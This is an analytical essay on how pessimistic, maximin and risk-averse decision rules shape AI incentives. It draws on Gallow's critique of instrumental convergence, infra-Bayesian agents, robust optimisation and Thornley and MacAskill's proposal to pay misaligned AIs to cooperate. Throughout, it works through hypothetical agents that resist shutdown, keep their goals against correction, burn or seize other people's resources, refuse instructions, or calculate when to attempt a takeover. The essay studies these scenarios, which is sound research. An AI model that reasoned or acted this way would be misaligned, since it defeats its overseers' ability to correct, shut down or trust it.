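In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow doubts that instrumental convergence is as strong as Bostrom suggests. He points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Having more options can also be a disadvantage, because they take time to think through and people who have fewer may resent it.

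To test the claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He gives every possible world a random value for Sia. The values are independent, have the same average, and are equally likely to fall above or below it. Sia then maximises expected utility. For any two acts, each is equally likely to have the higher expected utility, even if one of them is seizing resources.

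If Sia's random values follow a bell curve, Sia is somewhat biased towards acts that leave less to chance when there are three or more to choose from. An act that could lead to many different worlds has an expected utility close to the average, because good and bad worlds cancel out. An act that leads to one known world is more often the best choice, and also more often the worst. The effect is small. Suppose one act leads to a single world and each of two others leads to any of four worlds with equal odds. Sia chooses the certain act about 40 per cent of the time and each of the others about 30 per cent. In Gallow's own example, the figures are 38, 33 and 29 per cent. He also proves that each act in a choice between three has at least a 25 per cent chance of being chosen.

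If Sia were a maximin planner, it would no longer be equally likely to prefer either of two acts. Suppose one act leads to a known world and the other to one of two worlds, and Sia has no idea of the odds. It values the uncertain act at the worse of the two worlds. A third random world is better than the worse of two others 67 per cent of the time, so Sia prefers the certain act that often. If the uncertain act could lead to any of ten worlds, Sia would prefer the certain act 91 per cent of the time. If it could lead to only two, and the chance of each lay between 30 and 70 per cent, Sia would prefer the certain act about 57 per cent of the time. Known odds create no such bias between two acts, so the maximin planner is avoiding ambiguity here, not chance in general.

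A stronger dislike of the unknown does not necessarily make Sia more dangerous. Gallow considers whether Sia would want to eliminate humans to make the future more predictable, but he thinks it unclear that a world without them would be. Even if it were, the plan could depend heavily on how humans responded, so it might leave more to chance than living alongside them. A maximin Sia would give more weight to this uncertainty, but also to what people might do to it if it left them alone. It faces the same choice as the workshop owner, between one uncertain lawsuit and a threat that returns every period. Gallow's argument does suggest, however, that pessimism would discourage Sia from improving its own intelligence, because it could not predict what it would choose afterwards.

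Gallow finds a second bias, towards choices that allow more choices later. He describes a game in which Sia is offered a different prize each day and the game ends when it takes one. With five prizes, Sia takes the first only if it wants that one most, so it waits 80 per cent of the time. This is the same as the shutdown example above, with today's prize in place of shutdown. A pessimist that distrusted the later prizes enough would therefore be more likely to take the first one than to wait.

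This bias is not the same as a wish to survive. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Many more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so if Sia picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, it is much more likely to play than not. If Sia instead works out at each point what it would choose later, as the person with the coin bet did, it takes the safe option more often, but Gallow still expects it to be more likely to play than not.

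Gallow also finds that in many decisions Sia is likely to keep its desires. Suppose Sia will choose between two things, but must first decide whether to let someone change its desires. If it keeps them, it gets whichever thing it now prefers, whereas if it lets them be changed, and the new desires are equally likely to favour either thing, it gets one at random. With values drawn from a bell curve, Sia keeps its desires about 70 per cent of the time. A maximin Sia that knows nothing about what the new desires would favour keeps them 83 per cent of the time.

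Pessimism adds most to Bostrom's argument on goal preservation, because correcting an AI system's goals means asking it to accept a successor that it may not be able to predict. The effect depends on Sia trusting its present self. If Sia could predict what it would do with its old desires no better than with new ones, it would be equally likely to keep or change them.

Gallow stresses that being more likely to do something is different from being likely to do it. People who pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they rarely choose either. He concludes that these biases give some reason to worry about superintelligence but do not show that catastrophe is the default outcome.

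### What the agent believes about shutdown

In Turner and colleagues' model, shutdown is a state with one fixed reward, so the agent is uncertain only about what would happen if it stayed on. More pessimism can therefore only reduce the number of goals for which it resists shutdown. But if shutdown is worth less than anything that could happen while the agent is running, no amount of pessimism will make the agent accept it.

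An agent may also care about what happens after it is switched off. Suppose an agent manages a river and wants it to stay clean. It estimates that it has an 80 per cent chance of keeping the river clean and that human operators would have an 85 per cent chance. If it trusts these estimates, it lets the operators switch it off and take over. A maximin agent resists if it cannot rule out that its own chance is as low as 70 per cent and theirs as low as 40. If it also suspects a fault in its own software that would cut its chance to 30 per cent, it accepts shutdown again, though its goal has not changed.

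Turner and Tadepalli's theorem counts goals. A theorem about pessimistic agents in general would also need an account of which ambiguity sets they are likely to have. Gallow met a similar problem: he could assign probabilities to Sia's desires but knew of no natural way to assign them to the decisions Sia might face, so some of his results hold only for particular decisions. Ambiguity sets are at least as hard to count, because they depend on what an agent has seen and on which possibilities its designers decided it should not rule out.

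## Hopeless worst cases and the incentive to destroy resources

Designers who are reluctant to rule anything out may give an agent a very wide ambiguity set. If the set includes a model in which every plan ends equally badly, maximin ranks all plans as equal, as with the regulator past its breakdown point or the learner that finds every plan worthless. More often, the plans differ slightly even in the hopeless model, and those small differences determine which plan the agent chooses.

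Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, points out that humanity can't reduce its risk of extinction to zero, because a vacuum disturbance that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago could arrive at any moment. A rule that picks the act with the best worst outcome therefore recommends whatever act would be best if extinction were imminent, which Bostrom takes to mean that "we should all start partying as if there were no tomorrow". He proposes instead that people maximise the probability of avoiding existential disaster, a rule of thumb he calls *Maxipok*.

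The cruder rule, which looks only at worst outcomes, is the one that leads to celebrating. Suppose a society can celebrate, worth 10 now, or work on safety, worth 4 now. Survival is worth a further 1,000, and its chance is 90 per cent if the society celebrates and 95 per cent if it works. Working has the higher average value, 954 against 910. But in the worst outcome everyone dies either way, so the rule compares 10 with 4 and chooses celebrating.

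Maximin expected value does not lead to this conclusion just because extinction is possible. If the society cannot rule out a further, unavoidable catastrophe with a probability of up to *q*, it still works on safety unless *q* is above 88 per cent. But if the set includes a model in which extinction is certain, the society celebrates, however many hopeful models the set also includes.

### Infra-Bayesianism

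If an agent has probabilities for some of its doubts, it can take hopeless models seriously without letting them dictate its choice. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor introduced in 2020, combines uncertainty that has probabilities with uncertainty that doesn't. An ordinary Bayesian agent spreads its belief over hypotheses that each give a probability for everything it might observe. Kosoy and Diffractor object that the world is more complex than any agent in it, so none of the hypotheses an agent can compute will be exactly true. They therefore allow incomplete hypotheses, such as one that fixes every second digit of a sequence at 0 and leaves the other digits open.

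Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, which *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introductory series by Brittany Gelb, calls a credal set. The agent has a prior probability ζ<sub>i</sub> for each hypothesis *i* and applies maximin inside that hypothesis's set *C<sub>i</sub>*:

$$V(a)=\sum_i \zeta_i\,\min_{P\in C_i}\mathbb{E}_P\left[u(a)\right]$$

With a single hypothesis this is maximin, and with one distribution in each set it is expected utility. The full theory also allows more general objects than sets of distributions. The contamination set from the earlier examples is a case with two hypotheses, where one contains only the reference model and the other, with weight ε, contains every distribution.

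If a hypothesis gives every plan the same worst-case value, it adds the same amount to every plan's total and so cannot affect the choice. Even if its probability is 99 per cent, the agent plans entirely for the remaining 1 per cent, where its actions make a difference.

In the online discussion of the 2020 post, one reader tested this idea by imagining a gambler choosing between slot machines while a meteor might be about to hit. A meteor that kills the gambler whatever they do would not affect the choice if every action were then worthless, but the reader pointed out that some actions, such as tearful goodbyes, would still have some value. Suppose a day of gambling is worth 0.6 and a day of goodbyes 0.2 if there is no meteor, and 0 and 0.1 if there is one. A maximin agent that includes both possibilities in its set spends the day on goodbyes. An agent that gives the meteor a probability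 of 5 per cent values gambling at 0.57 and goodbyes at about 0.2, so it gambles. It would choose goodbyes only if that probability passed 80 per cent.

One reply accepted the reader's analysis for an agent without a prior on the meteor, but added that an agent with a prior would still do something that takes very little away from the gambling, such as calling its parents. If the call loses 0.002 of the value of the day's gambling and is worth 0.05 if the meteor comes, then it is worth making when the probability of the meteor is 5 per cent.

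Infra-Bayesianism also has its own way of updating on evidence, in which the agent remembers, for each model, what it would have received if the evidence had been different. In the earlier example, a person tosses a coin and bets on black after heads and red after tails, then sells the bet for 40 because one colour alone has a worst case of 30. Suppose the coin lands heads and a fraction *q* of the balls are black. For an infra-Bayesian agent, keeping the bet is worth 50*q* for heads plus 50(1 − *q*) for the tails that didn't happen, which is 50 under every model. Selling is worth 20 plus 50(1 − *q*), which is 35 in the worst case. The agent keeps the bet, so it has no reason to pay anyone to prevent the offer.

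### Burning energy so that nobody else can use it

The same discussion contains an argument that a maximin agent would want to destroy resources. A reader asked when an agent's actions could limit the adversary, which Kosoy and Diffractor call Murphy. If the agent knows only that the world must always look like a legal chessboard, Murphy can answer every move with a board on which the agent is in checkmate, so no move is better than another.

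The reader suggested that actions do matter when causing harm uses up a resource. For any action there is a model in which a hidden superintelligence punishes it, so these threats cancel out. But even a superintelligence would need energy to turn the world into a hellscape, and the less energy there is, the less harm it could do. An agent that couldn't rule out such a superintelligence would therefore have a reason to burn the energy first, and the reader imagined it building "entropy-bombs".

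One of the developers agreed that threats against every action cancel, and then worked out the case in which they don't. The agent has two hypotheses. In the ordinary world, acting normally is worth 1. In the hostile world, the attainable harm grows with the available energy, and acting normally is worth 0. Burning energy is worth *x*<sub>1</sub> in the ordinary world and *x*<sub>0</sub> in the hostile one. If ζ is the probability of the hostile world, the agent burns energy when

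$$\zeta x_0>(1-\zeta)(1-x_1)$$

The left side is what burning gains in the hostile world and the right side is what it loses in the ordinary one, each weighted by the probability of that world. Suppose burning is worth 0.3 in both worlds. A maximin agent that puts both worlds in one set burns, however unlikely the hostile world seems, because its worst case is 0.3 if it burns and 0 if it doesn't. An agent with a prior burns only if the hostile world has a probability above 0.7.

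That high threshold depends on burning being expensive, as the next table shows.

| Value of burning in the ordinary world | Value of burning in the hostile world | Probability of the hostile world above which the agent burns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 25% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 3% |

The last row could describe an agent destroying energy it had little use for, such as somebody else's. The prior protects the agent's own essential supplies well, but protects other people's supplies only if the agent cares about them or expects them to resist.

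The threshold also depends on the scale of the harm. If acting normally in the hostile world were worth −1,000 instead of 0, the agent in the first row would burn once the probability of that world passed 0.07 per cent. If the harm has no limit, the argument can become a version of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss controls the decision. This doesn't happen when values are limited to between 0 and 1.

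Adding a model in which the agent needs its energy weakens the case for burning it. Suppose there may be a shortage in which acting normally is worth 1 and burning is worth 0. If the agent cannot randomise, maximin over all three worlds now gives both plans a worst case of 0 and no longer favours burning. If it can, its best choice is to burn with a probability of about 77 per cent, which guarantees 0.23. For an agent with a prior, the shortage is one more reason to keep the energy. The developer made a related point about hypotheses in which the agent loses unless it follows one exact sequence of actions. These hypotheses still affect its choice, and if it has several, it follows the most probable, so its behaviour can depend closely on the prior.

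The agent may not have to decide at the start. The developer expected the best plan to be acting normally and burning energy only if things went badly. Suppose this plan is worth 1 in the ordinary world and 0.2 in the hostile one, because the warning comes late, while burning at once is worth 0.3 in both. The agent with a prior then burns at once only if it thinks the hostile world is more than 87.5 per cent likely. A maximin agent still burns at once, because that guarantees 0.3 rather than 0.2, but it would wait if warnings came early enough to raise the value of waiting in the hostile world above 0.3.

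Another reader described an agent that understands all of physics except one particle, which it assumes will behave as badly as possible. If data from an experiment on the particle passed through an insecure computer, the agent would assume that the computer was now running a hostile superintelligence, and the agent might blow up the laboratory. The reply was that an infra-Bayesian agent starts with a prior over hypotheses rather than total ignorance. This helps if some hypothesis with a reasonable prior makes the particle harmless. If every hypothesis left the particle's behaviour open, the agent might still blow up the laboratory.

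### Worst cases that depend on the decision

Operations researchers had already studied planners that can make their own worst case less severe. In ordinary *robust optimisation*, a planner looks for a decision that works for every value of the unknown quantities within a fixed set. *Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (Nohadani and Sharma, 2016) lets that set depend on the decision.

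One example is a journey from A to B over a network of roads. Any road may turn out to be up to 50 per cent longer than expected, but the total of these extensions is limited, so the adversary can extend one road fully or several roads partly. The planner may also choose one road and cut its maximum extension to 10 per cent.

| Planner | Route | Expected length | Worst-case length |
|---|---|---|---|
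| Trusts the expected lengths | A–C–B | 95 | 127 |
| Plans for the worst case | A–E–F–G–H–B | 97.4 | 110.15 |
| Plans for the worst case and can make one road more predictable | A–E–C–B | 95.3 | 108.1 |

The last planner secures the long road from C to B and then uses it. Its route is better than the ordinary robust route both in the worst case and on the expected lengths, because the planner no longer has to avoid the unpredictable road. Nohadani and Sharma call this "proactive uncertainty control". Their other examples include medical tests and strengthening fragile roads before a disaster. They also prove that such problems are NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly, but they give workable methods for some sets that depend on yes-or-no decisions.

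Burning energy has the same structure, since the agent's decision limits what the adversary can do. Suppose the agent holds 100 units of energy, and keeping *e* units is worth 20√*e*. In the worst case, a hostile power does 2 units of harm with each unit the agent keeps. If the agent keeps everything, it gains 200 and loses 200. A maximin agent does best by keeping 25 units and burning 75, for a net value of 50. But the road planner reduces its uncertainty without destroying the road, and an agent with an energy store might be able to reduce its uncertainty without burning the energy.

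Now suppose the agent can pay 30 for a lock that cuts the harm to 0.2 per unit. It buys the lock and keeps all its energy, because that leaves it with 150 in the worst case. An agent that gave the hostile power a probability of 10 per cent would neither burn energy nor buy the lock. It would buy the lock if the probability were above about 17 per cent. If no lock were for sale, it would start burning energy at 50 per cent.

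Destroying a resource is therefore the best precaution only when the agent has no easier way to keep an adversary from using it. If guarding the resource is easier, the agent has an incentive to control it instead. When the resource belongs to someone else, guarding it may mean seizing it, which seems a more likely result of pessimism than an entropy-bomb.

*On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2026) measures what a planner loses by ignoring its influence on the ambiguity set. In one problem, a shop sets prices and orders stock, and the range of plausible demand depends on the prices. In the other, a firm chooses where to open facilities, and customers' demand depends on how near they are. Planners that accounted for this influence were less often misled about how well their plans would do. The gap between promised and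 actual results fell by up to 65 per cent on average in the shop problem, and costs on new data fell by up to 7 per cent in the location problem. The calculations took 2 to 25 times as long. These planners influence demand as a side effect of doing business, so the experiments don't show them spending money to control it.

### Is this ordinary risk aversion?

The developer first answered the reader that spending resources to guard against the worst outcomes is "just ordinary risk aversion". This corrects one mistake, which is to treat Murphy as a real enemy. The agent burns energy only if some model in its set makes energy dangerous, and it does so for protection, just as the plant's agent took out insurance.

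Risk aversion, however, concerns known odds, and the agent in the first example doesn't know the odds. The values of 1, 0.3 and 0 are utilities, so they already include any dislike of risk. If the agent knew the hostile world had a 1 per cent probability, acting normally would have an expected utility of 0.99, so it would not burn.

If the values were amounts of money, a very risk-averse agent might also burn. Suppose its utility from an amount *c* is −1/*c*, and acting normally leaves it with 0.001 in the hostile world. If the hostile world has a probability of 1 per cent, the agent burns, as the maximin agent does, so that choice alone would not distinguish them. Once evidence lowers the probability to one in a million, the risk-averse agent stops burning, while the maximin agent continues until it removes the hostile model from its set.

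In the same discussion, a developer claimed that any risk aversion can be redescribed mathematically as assuming the worst about some uncertain part of the world, represented by a set of possible models. Another participant questioned what such a set would mean. If the agent's attitude to risk determines the set, the set no longer shows which models the evidence leaves open. Describing the motive as ordinary risk aversion also does not make the behaviour safe, since a very cautious owner of a large energy supply could do a lot of damage.

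### What the first implemented agents did

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) presents what it describes as the first proof of concept of such an agent. It tests the agent on four kinds of small problem, mostly choices between two slot machines, or arms, that pay 1 or nothing.

When the agent had a single hypothesis set containing one distribution, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian learner, as the formula implies. The researchers then let the payout chances change at every step, between 30 and 70 per cent for one arm and between 40 and 80 per cent for the other. The agent always pulled the second arm because that arm's worst case was better, and by design it would not switch even if the first arm kept paying more. Its greatest possible regret is 0.3 per pull, compared with 0.5 for a Bayesian agent that firmly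 and wrongly believes the first arm is better. But the researchers chose Bayesian agents with extreme beliefs for this comparison, and they acknowledge that one with a uniform prior would also have picked the second arm.

They also tried *Newcomb's problem*, in which an open box holds 1 dollar and a predictor puts 10 dollars in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take just the closed box. The agent correctly took only the closed box when the predictor was right more than 55 per cent of the time, and both boxes when it was less accurate. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

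In the last test, one arm paid out 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, and the agent didn't know which was which. In a risky world, the better arm was also a trap, with a chance of losing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was better but none to whether the world was risky.

| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
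|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In the risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent matched a Bayesian with accurate beliefs and did far better than one with badly mistaken beliefs. In the mostly safe worlds, its regret was 39.6, about a hundred times the Bayesian's. Pulling the worse arm 99 times would produce the same regret, so the agent seems to have learned which arm gave the higher reward and then avoided it.

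Because the researchers gave the agent no prior for the trap, this last test has the same form as plain maximin over the ordinary and hostile worlds. But the precaution here was to avoid the better arm, and the agent had no way to remove the trap. None of the problems let an action change what the agent would face later, so they could not show whether it would burn, lock up or store energy. The researchers leave many-step problems to future work. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* includes an algorithm for planning over a fixed number of steps, but *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* concludes that the general guarantees anyone can currently prove about infra-Bayesian learners are "pretty weak".

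## Would risk-averse AI systems attempt a takeover?

Most of the agents discussed so far are pessimistic because they are unsure of the odds. Designers could instead make an AI system risk-averse in the ordinary sense, so that it dislikes gambles even when it knows the odds. The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill recommend this in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI.

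A *misaligned* AI system has goals that its developers did not intend, such as making paperclips. It may have little to lose by rebelling, because its developers would modify it or shut it down if it pursued its goals openly. Thornley and MacAskill suggest giving it something to lose by paying it to cooperate and letting it spend the money more or less as it likes. If the AI is risk-neutral and thinks it has an even chance of taking over the universe, the developers would have to offer it more than half the universe. But a few hundred dollars would be enough if the AI is sufficiently risk-averse.

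### Buying cooperation

Thornley and MacAskill's main example is an AI with the utility function

$$u(w)=1-e^{-0.01w}$$

where *w* is its wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments. Utility is 0 when the AI has nothing, 0.63 at 100 dollars and 0.98 at 394 dollars, and it never reaches 1. Economists call this *constant absolute risk aversion*, because the AI makes the same choice between two gambles however rich it already is. The number 0.01, written α, sets how strongly it dislikes risk.

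Suppose a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of winning the AI everything and otherwise leaves it with nothing. Its expected utility is 0.5, however much "everything" is. If the AI cooperates, it thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that the developers will keep their promise to pay *x* dollars. If *p* is the chance of payment and *q* the chance that a rebellion succeeds, the AI cooperates when

$$x>\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{p}{p-q}$$

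In their example, Thornley and MacAskill round this up to 394 dollars. If the AI discounts future payments at 10 per cent a year, that is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. They recommend paying tens or hundreds of times more, partly in case they have misjudged the AI's attitude to risk. Even a rival who offered the AI the whole universe could not outbid the developers if the AI thought the chance of being paid was 50 per cent or less.

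Developers have a lot of room for error in choosing α. If it were 10,000 times smaller, the AI would want about 3.94 million dollars, or roughly 1,000 dollars a day, which might still be affordable for a very capable AI. If α is too large, the AI may misbehave by stealing small sums. In Thornley and MacAskill's example, it can either steal 10 dollars with a 99 per cent chance of success or cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of 394 dollars. At α = 0.01 it cooperates, since stealing has an expected utility of only 0.09. It would steal if α were above about 0.07.

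The formula has no solution when *q* is as large as *p*. Thornley and MacAskill accept that an AI that is almost certain it could take over would do so, whatever wage it was offered. They hope to make deals with earlier, less powerful systems and to use those systems' work to align later ones.

### Takeover to prevent a catastrophe

This utility function is bounded above but not below, so a risk-averse AI cares enormously about very bad outcomes. If a takeover would let it prevent them, it might seem to have a strong reason to attempt one.

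Thornley and MacAskill test this with an AI that wants blue paperclips to exist and red ones not to. Its utility is 1 − exp(−0.01*p*), where *p* is now the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones, and each dollar always creates one blue paperclip or prevents one red one. This AI would turn down a near-certainty of unlimited blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones.

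Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe that creates 2,000 red paperclips, and only a successful takeover can prevent it. The AI can rebel, with a 50 per cent chance of success, or cooperate, with a 51 per cent chance of receiving 394 dollars.

| Outcome | If it rebels | If it cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, with no payment | 10% | 9.8% |
| Catastrophe, with 394 dollars to spend on blue paperclips | 0% | 10.2% |
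| No catastrophe | 90% | 80% |

Cooperating doubles the chance of a catastrophe, but the AI still prefers it. Under this utility function, 394 blue paperclips remove about 98 per cent of the harm that 2,000 red ones do. The 10.2 per cent chance of a mitigated catastrophe is therefore about as bad as a 0.2 per cent chance of an unmitigated one. In total, cooperating is as bad as a just under 10 per cent chance of an unmitigated catastrophe.

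For large catastrophes, Thornley and MacAskill show that the AI cooperates when

$$x>\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{mitigated}\mid\text{cooperate})}{\Pr(\text{unmitigated}\mid\text{rebel})-\Pr(\text{unmitigated}\mid\text{cooperate})}$$

The fraction is 0.102/0.002, or 51, so the payment is again about 393 dollars. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 per cent instead of 20, both parts of the fraction would shrink by the same factor and the payment would not change.

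The argument works only if the payment is still useful after the catastrophe, just as the household with a reserve was protected only if its savings survived. If money were worthless in a catastrophe, the AI would face a 20 per cent chance of an unmitigated catastrophe if it cooperated and a 10 per cent chance if it rebelled, and no payment could change its choice. If *m* is the chance that a payment remains useful, the AI cooperates only if *pm* is greater than *q*. With a 90 per cent chance of payment (*p*) and a 50 per cent chance of a successful takeover (*q*), *m* has to be above about 56 per cent.

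### Disobedience to avoid a hellish future

An AI that wouldn't rebel might still refuse instructions. Thornley and MacAskill describe an AI that cares only about human welfare and is risk-averse about it. Its developers ask it to do something that would almost certainly make people much better off but slightly raise the chance of a hellish future. The AI may refuse even if the developers think the risk is well worth taking. It might even try to drive humanity extinct, because extinction would rule out anything worse. This resembles the agent that burned its energy, except that here the odds are known.

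Payment also helps in this case, because an obedient AI has money to spend if the catastrophe comes. If *m* is the chance that the AI both receives its payment and can use it in a catastrophe, and the payment is large, the AI obeys as long as its instructions multiply the risk by less than 1/(1 − *m*). Thornley and MacAskill put this limit at about 2 when *m* is 50 per cent and 10 when it is 90 per cent. For the AI to obey instructions that multiply the risk by 1,000, *m* would have to be more than 99.9 per cent.

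The size of the payment matters more here than in the first example. Even if the AI were certain to receive and be able to use 394 dollars, it would not tolerate a factor above about 51, because the payment leaves about 2 per cent of the harm. With 1,000 dollars, the limit is about 22,000.

A large factor is easy to reach when the original risk is tiny, and Thornley and MacAskill concede that payment doesn't fully solve the problem. They advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximising welfare without constraints. If an AI's goal is to follow instructions within limits, its worst outcome would be breaking those limits badly, so aversion to that outcome should make it more obedient.

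### Takeover to make the future predictable

Cooperating may also be riskier than it seems. If the AI spends its wages on paperclips, its actions will slightly change what other people do, including when they have children and so who is born. Those people will run different companies and buy different things, which could greatly change the number of paperclips in the distant future. An AI in control of the world would be less exposed to these chance effects, so an AI that dislikes variance has another reason to rebel.

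Thornley and MacAskill add the same kind of random noise, *Y*, to every outcome except a successful takeover, which they suppose yields 1,000 extra paperclips. Write *M* for the average of exp(−0.01*Y*). The AI cooperates when

$$0.49M+0.51Me^{-0.01x}<0.5M+0.5e^{-10}$$

The left side is the average loss of utility from cooperating, and the right side is the average loss from rebelling. Noise multiplies everything except the last term, the loss after a successful takeover, which was already close to zero. More noise therefore makes both choices worse by nearly the same proportion. The necessary payment is 392.95 paperclips' worth of resources without noise and 393.18 with unlimited noise.

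This result requires the noise to be the same after cooperating as after a failed rebellion. If the noise instead follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10,100 paperclips when the AI cooperates and 10,000 when its rebellion fails, the average loss from cooperating is larger by a factor of about e<sup>100</sup>. The AI then rebels however much it is offered, if it isn't certain to be paid. With the two figures swapped, it would cooperate without payment. An AI that cared about the distant future in this way might choose almost entirely by which plan would leave human affairs slightly more predictable if it failed, and it's hard to say which plan that would be.

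### What readers objected

Several readers questioned the proposal online, and Thornley answered many of them. One reader argued that the developers themselves are a continuing danger to the AI, because they might take away its wealth at any time through error or a change of politics, whereas an escape attempt has to succeed only once. Over a long enough period, staying could therefore be riskier than escaping.

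Thornley replied that this AI is effectively short-sighted. However much it has, it wants roughly the next 400 dollars and cares little about anything beyond that. If the developers pay it 10 dollars a day, with a 0.1 per cent chance each day that the payments stop for good, the arrangement will probably end within two years. But if the AI keeps what it has already earned, its expected utility is still about 0.99, so it would rebel only if it were about 99 per cent sure of success. The workshop's owner was much more willing to take a risk because they valued income in every future period.

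The reply is weaker if the AI cannot use its earnings until much later. Suppose it wants paperclips to exist in the distant future and must protect its wealth until then, with a 5 per cent chance of losing everything each year. After 14 years, the chance that it still has anything is below one half, so it would do better to attempt a takeover that has an even chance of success and would make its wealth safe. Designers therefore need to know what an AI wants and when it wants it, as well as how risk-averse it is.

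The same reader asked how the AI would respond to threats. An adversary might demand its help in taking over the world and threaten to create a huge number of red paperclips if it refused. Thornley compares the chances of an unmitigated catastrophe, in which the adversary carries out the threat and the developers' payments fail to help. Suppose that if the AI refuses, the adversary has a 10 per cent chance of carrying out the threat and the payments have a 20 per cent chance of failing. If the AI gives in, these chances are 2 and 90 per cent, because the developers stop paying. The chance of an unmitigated catastrophe is then 2 per cent if the AI refuses and 1.8 per cent if it gives in, so it gives in. If payments after a refusal failed only 10 per cent of the time, the AI would refuse.

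Thornley expects the developers to win this contest, since they can watch the AI closely and have a record of keeping their word, while the threat may be a test. The reader objected that some threats are so large that no payment could outweigh them. The AI would then give in whenever that made the catastrophe less likely, even if the threat had only a tiny chance of being real. Thornley suggested that developers could offer extra money to an AI that reports a threat and often test it with fake threats.

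Another reader considered an AI whose developers ask it for advice on controlling a much more powerful successor. If they ignore good advice, the successor may destroy everything, including whatever the AI has gained. The reader argued that the AI would then give honest advice only if the developers were more likely to recognise it than the AI was to escape, and that risk aversion would not help. Thornley proposed two payments. The first rewards good behaviour whether or not the developers accept the advice, so the AI still has something to lose. The second comes later, if people survive and approve of what the AI did, which gives it a reason to offer advice that works.

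A third critic thought it might be better to have AIs that gamble, because a failed takeover attempt would convince people of the danger, while a deal in a laboratory might not. The critic also worried that risk aversion could make misaligned AIs wait until a takeover was more likely to succeed, or make them too cautious to accept deals. Thornley answered that an AI would attempt a takeover only if it had some real chance of success, so getting evidence this way would be very risky. He thought developers could learn as much by giving a risk-averse AI $1,000 and seeing what it bought.

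### When the AI doesn't know the odds

These arguments give the AI a definite probability for each outcome. An AI considering rebellion would probably not have one. Suppose instead that it has the same utility function but applies maximin to a range of probabilities. Write *p̲* for the lowest chance of payment that it cannot rule out and *q̲* for the lowest chance that a takeover succeeds. If it must choose one plan outright, it cooperates when

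$$x>\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{\underline p}{\underline p-\underline q}$$

If *p̲* is no higher than *q̲*, no payment is enough. The next table gives the smallest sufficient payment for several invented ranges, with α = 0.01.

| Chance that the developers pay | Chance that a takeover succeeds | Smallest sufficient payment |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 179 dollars |
| 60% | 30% to 70% | 69 dollars |
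| 45% to 75% | 50% | None is enough |
| 45% to 75% | 30% to 70% | 110 dollars |
| 30% to 90% | 45% to 55% | None is enough |

Doubt about the takeover lowers the payment needed to satisfy the AI, while doubt about the payment can mean that no offer is enough, even though the midpoint of each range stays the same. As with the two tanks, the AI may rebel if it understands its own abilities better than it understands the people who promised to pay it.

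Developers can reduce the AI's uncertainty about payment by keeping their promises. Using the workshop owner's 5 per cent cut-off, the AI could rule out a chance of payment below about 55 per cent after five kept promises out of five, and below 97 per cent after a hundred out of a hundred. No comparable record exists for takeovers, and an apparent opportunity might be a test, so the lowest plausible chance of a takeover succeeding could stay very low.

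This works only if the AI believes the record and expects developers to keep larger promises as reliably as small ones. Thornley and MacAskill note that developers control nearly everything an AI sees, which makes it hard for the AI to trust evidence that they pay. They suggest public commitments, honest communication channels that nobody uses for fake offers, and charitable trusts with a legal duty to meet AIs' reasonable requests. For a maximin AI, the most important measures are those that rule out its worst suspicions, since another payment won't reassure it if it suspects that all the earlier ones were staged.

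Fear of rivals can also weaken the deal. One reader pointed out that an AI may believe rival systems are appearing elsewhere, so waiting quietly isn't safe. If it cannot rule out that a rival will soon make its wages worthless, *p̲* falls even if the developers are perfectly honest. Worst-case planning also makes the refusal problem worse. An AI that is 90 per cent sure its money would help in a catastrophe tolerates a tenfold increase in risk, but if it cannot rule out that the probability is as low as 50 per cent, it tolerates only a doubling.

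The AI may also hedge between the two plans by choosing at random. Suppose it considers two models, and the payment is large enough to bring the AI's utility close to 1. In the first model, its developers are unreliable and weak, so it has a 30 per cent chance of being paid if it cooperates and a 60 per cent chance of a successful takeover if it rebels. In the second, they are reliable and strong, and those chances are 90 and 10 per cent. The worst-case expected utility is 0.3 for cooperating and 0.1 for rebelling, so an AI that must choose one plan cooperates. But if it rebels with a probability of 55 per cent, its expected utility is about 0.46 under both models.

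As with the coin in the urn example, the hedge works only if the AI commits to the result, because if chance picked rebellion, the AI would then prefer to cooperate. To prevent such a hedge, developers could try to make the AI's two models more alike, for example by showing that the developers would keep their promises and would also stop a rebellion.

### What researchers have measured in language models

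An AI's attitude to risk matters to these arguments only if it is consistent across situations. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compares six models on three tasks. All but Grok 4 rank in nearly the same order of caution on every task, with none of the five moving more than one place. This suggests that a model can have a general tendency towards caution, but the ranking does not show how cautious any model would be with more at stake.

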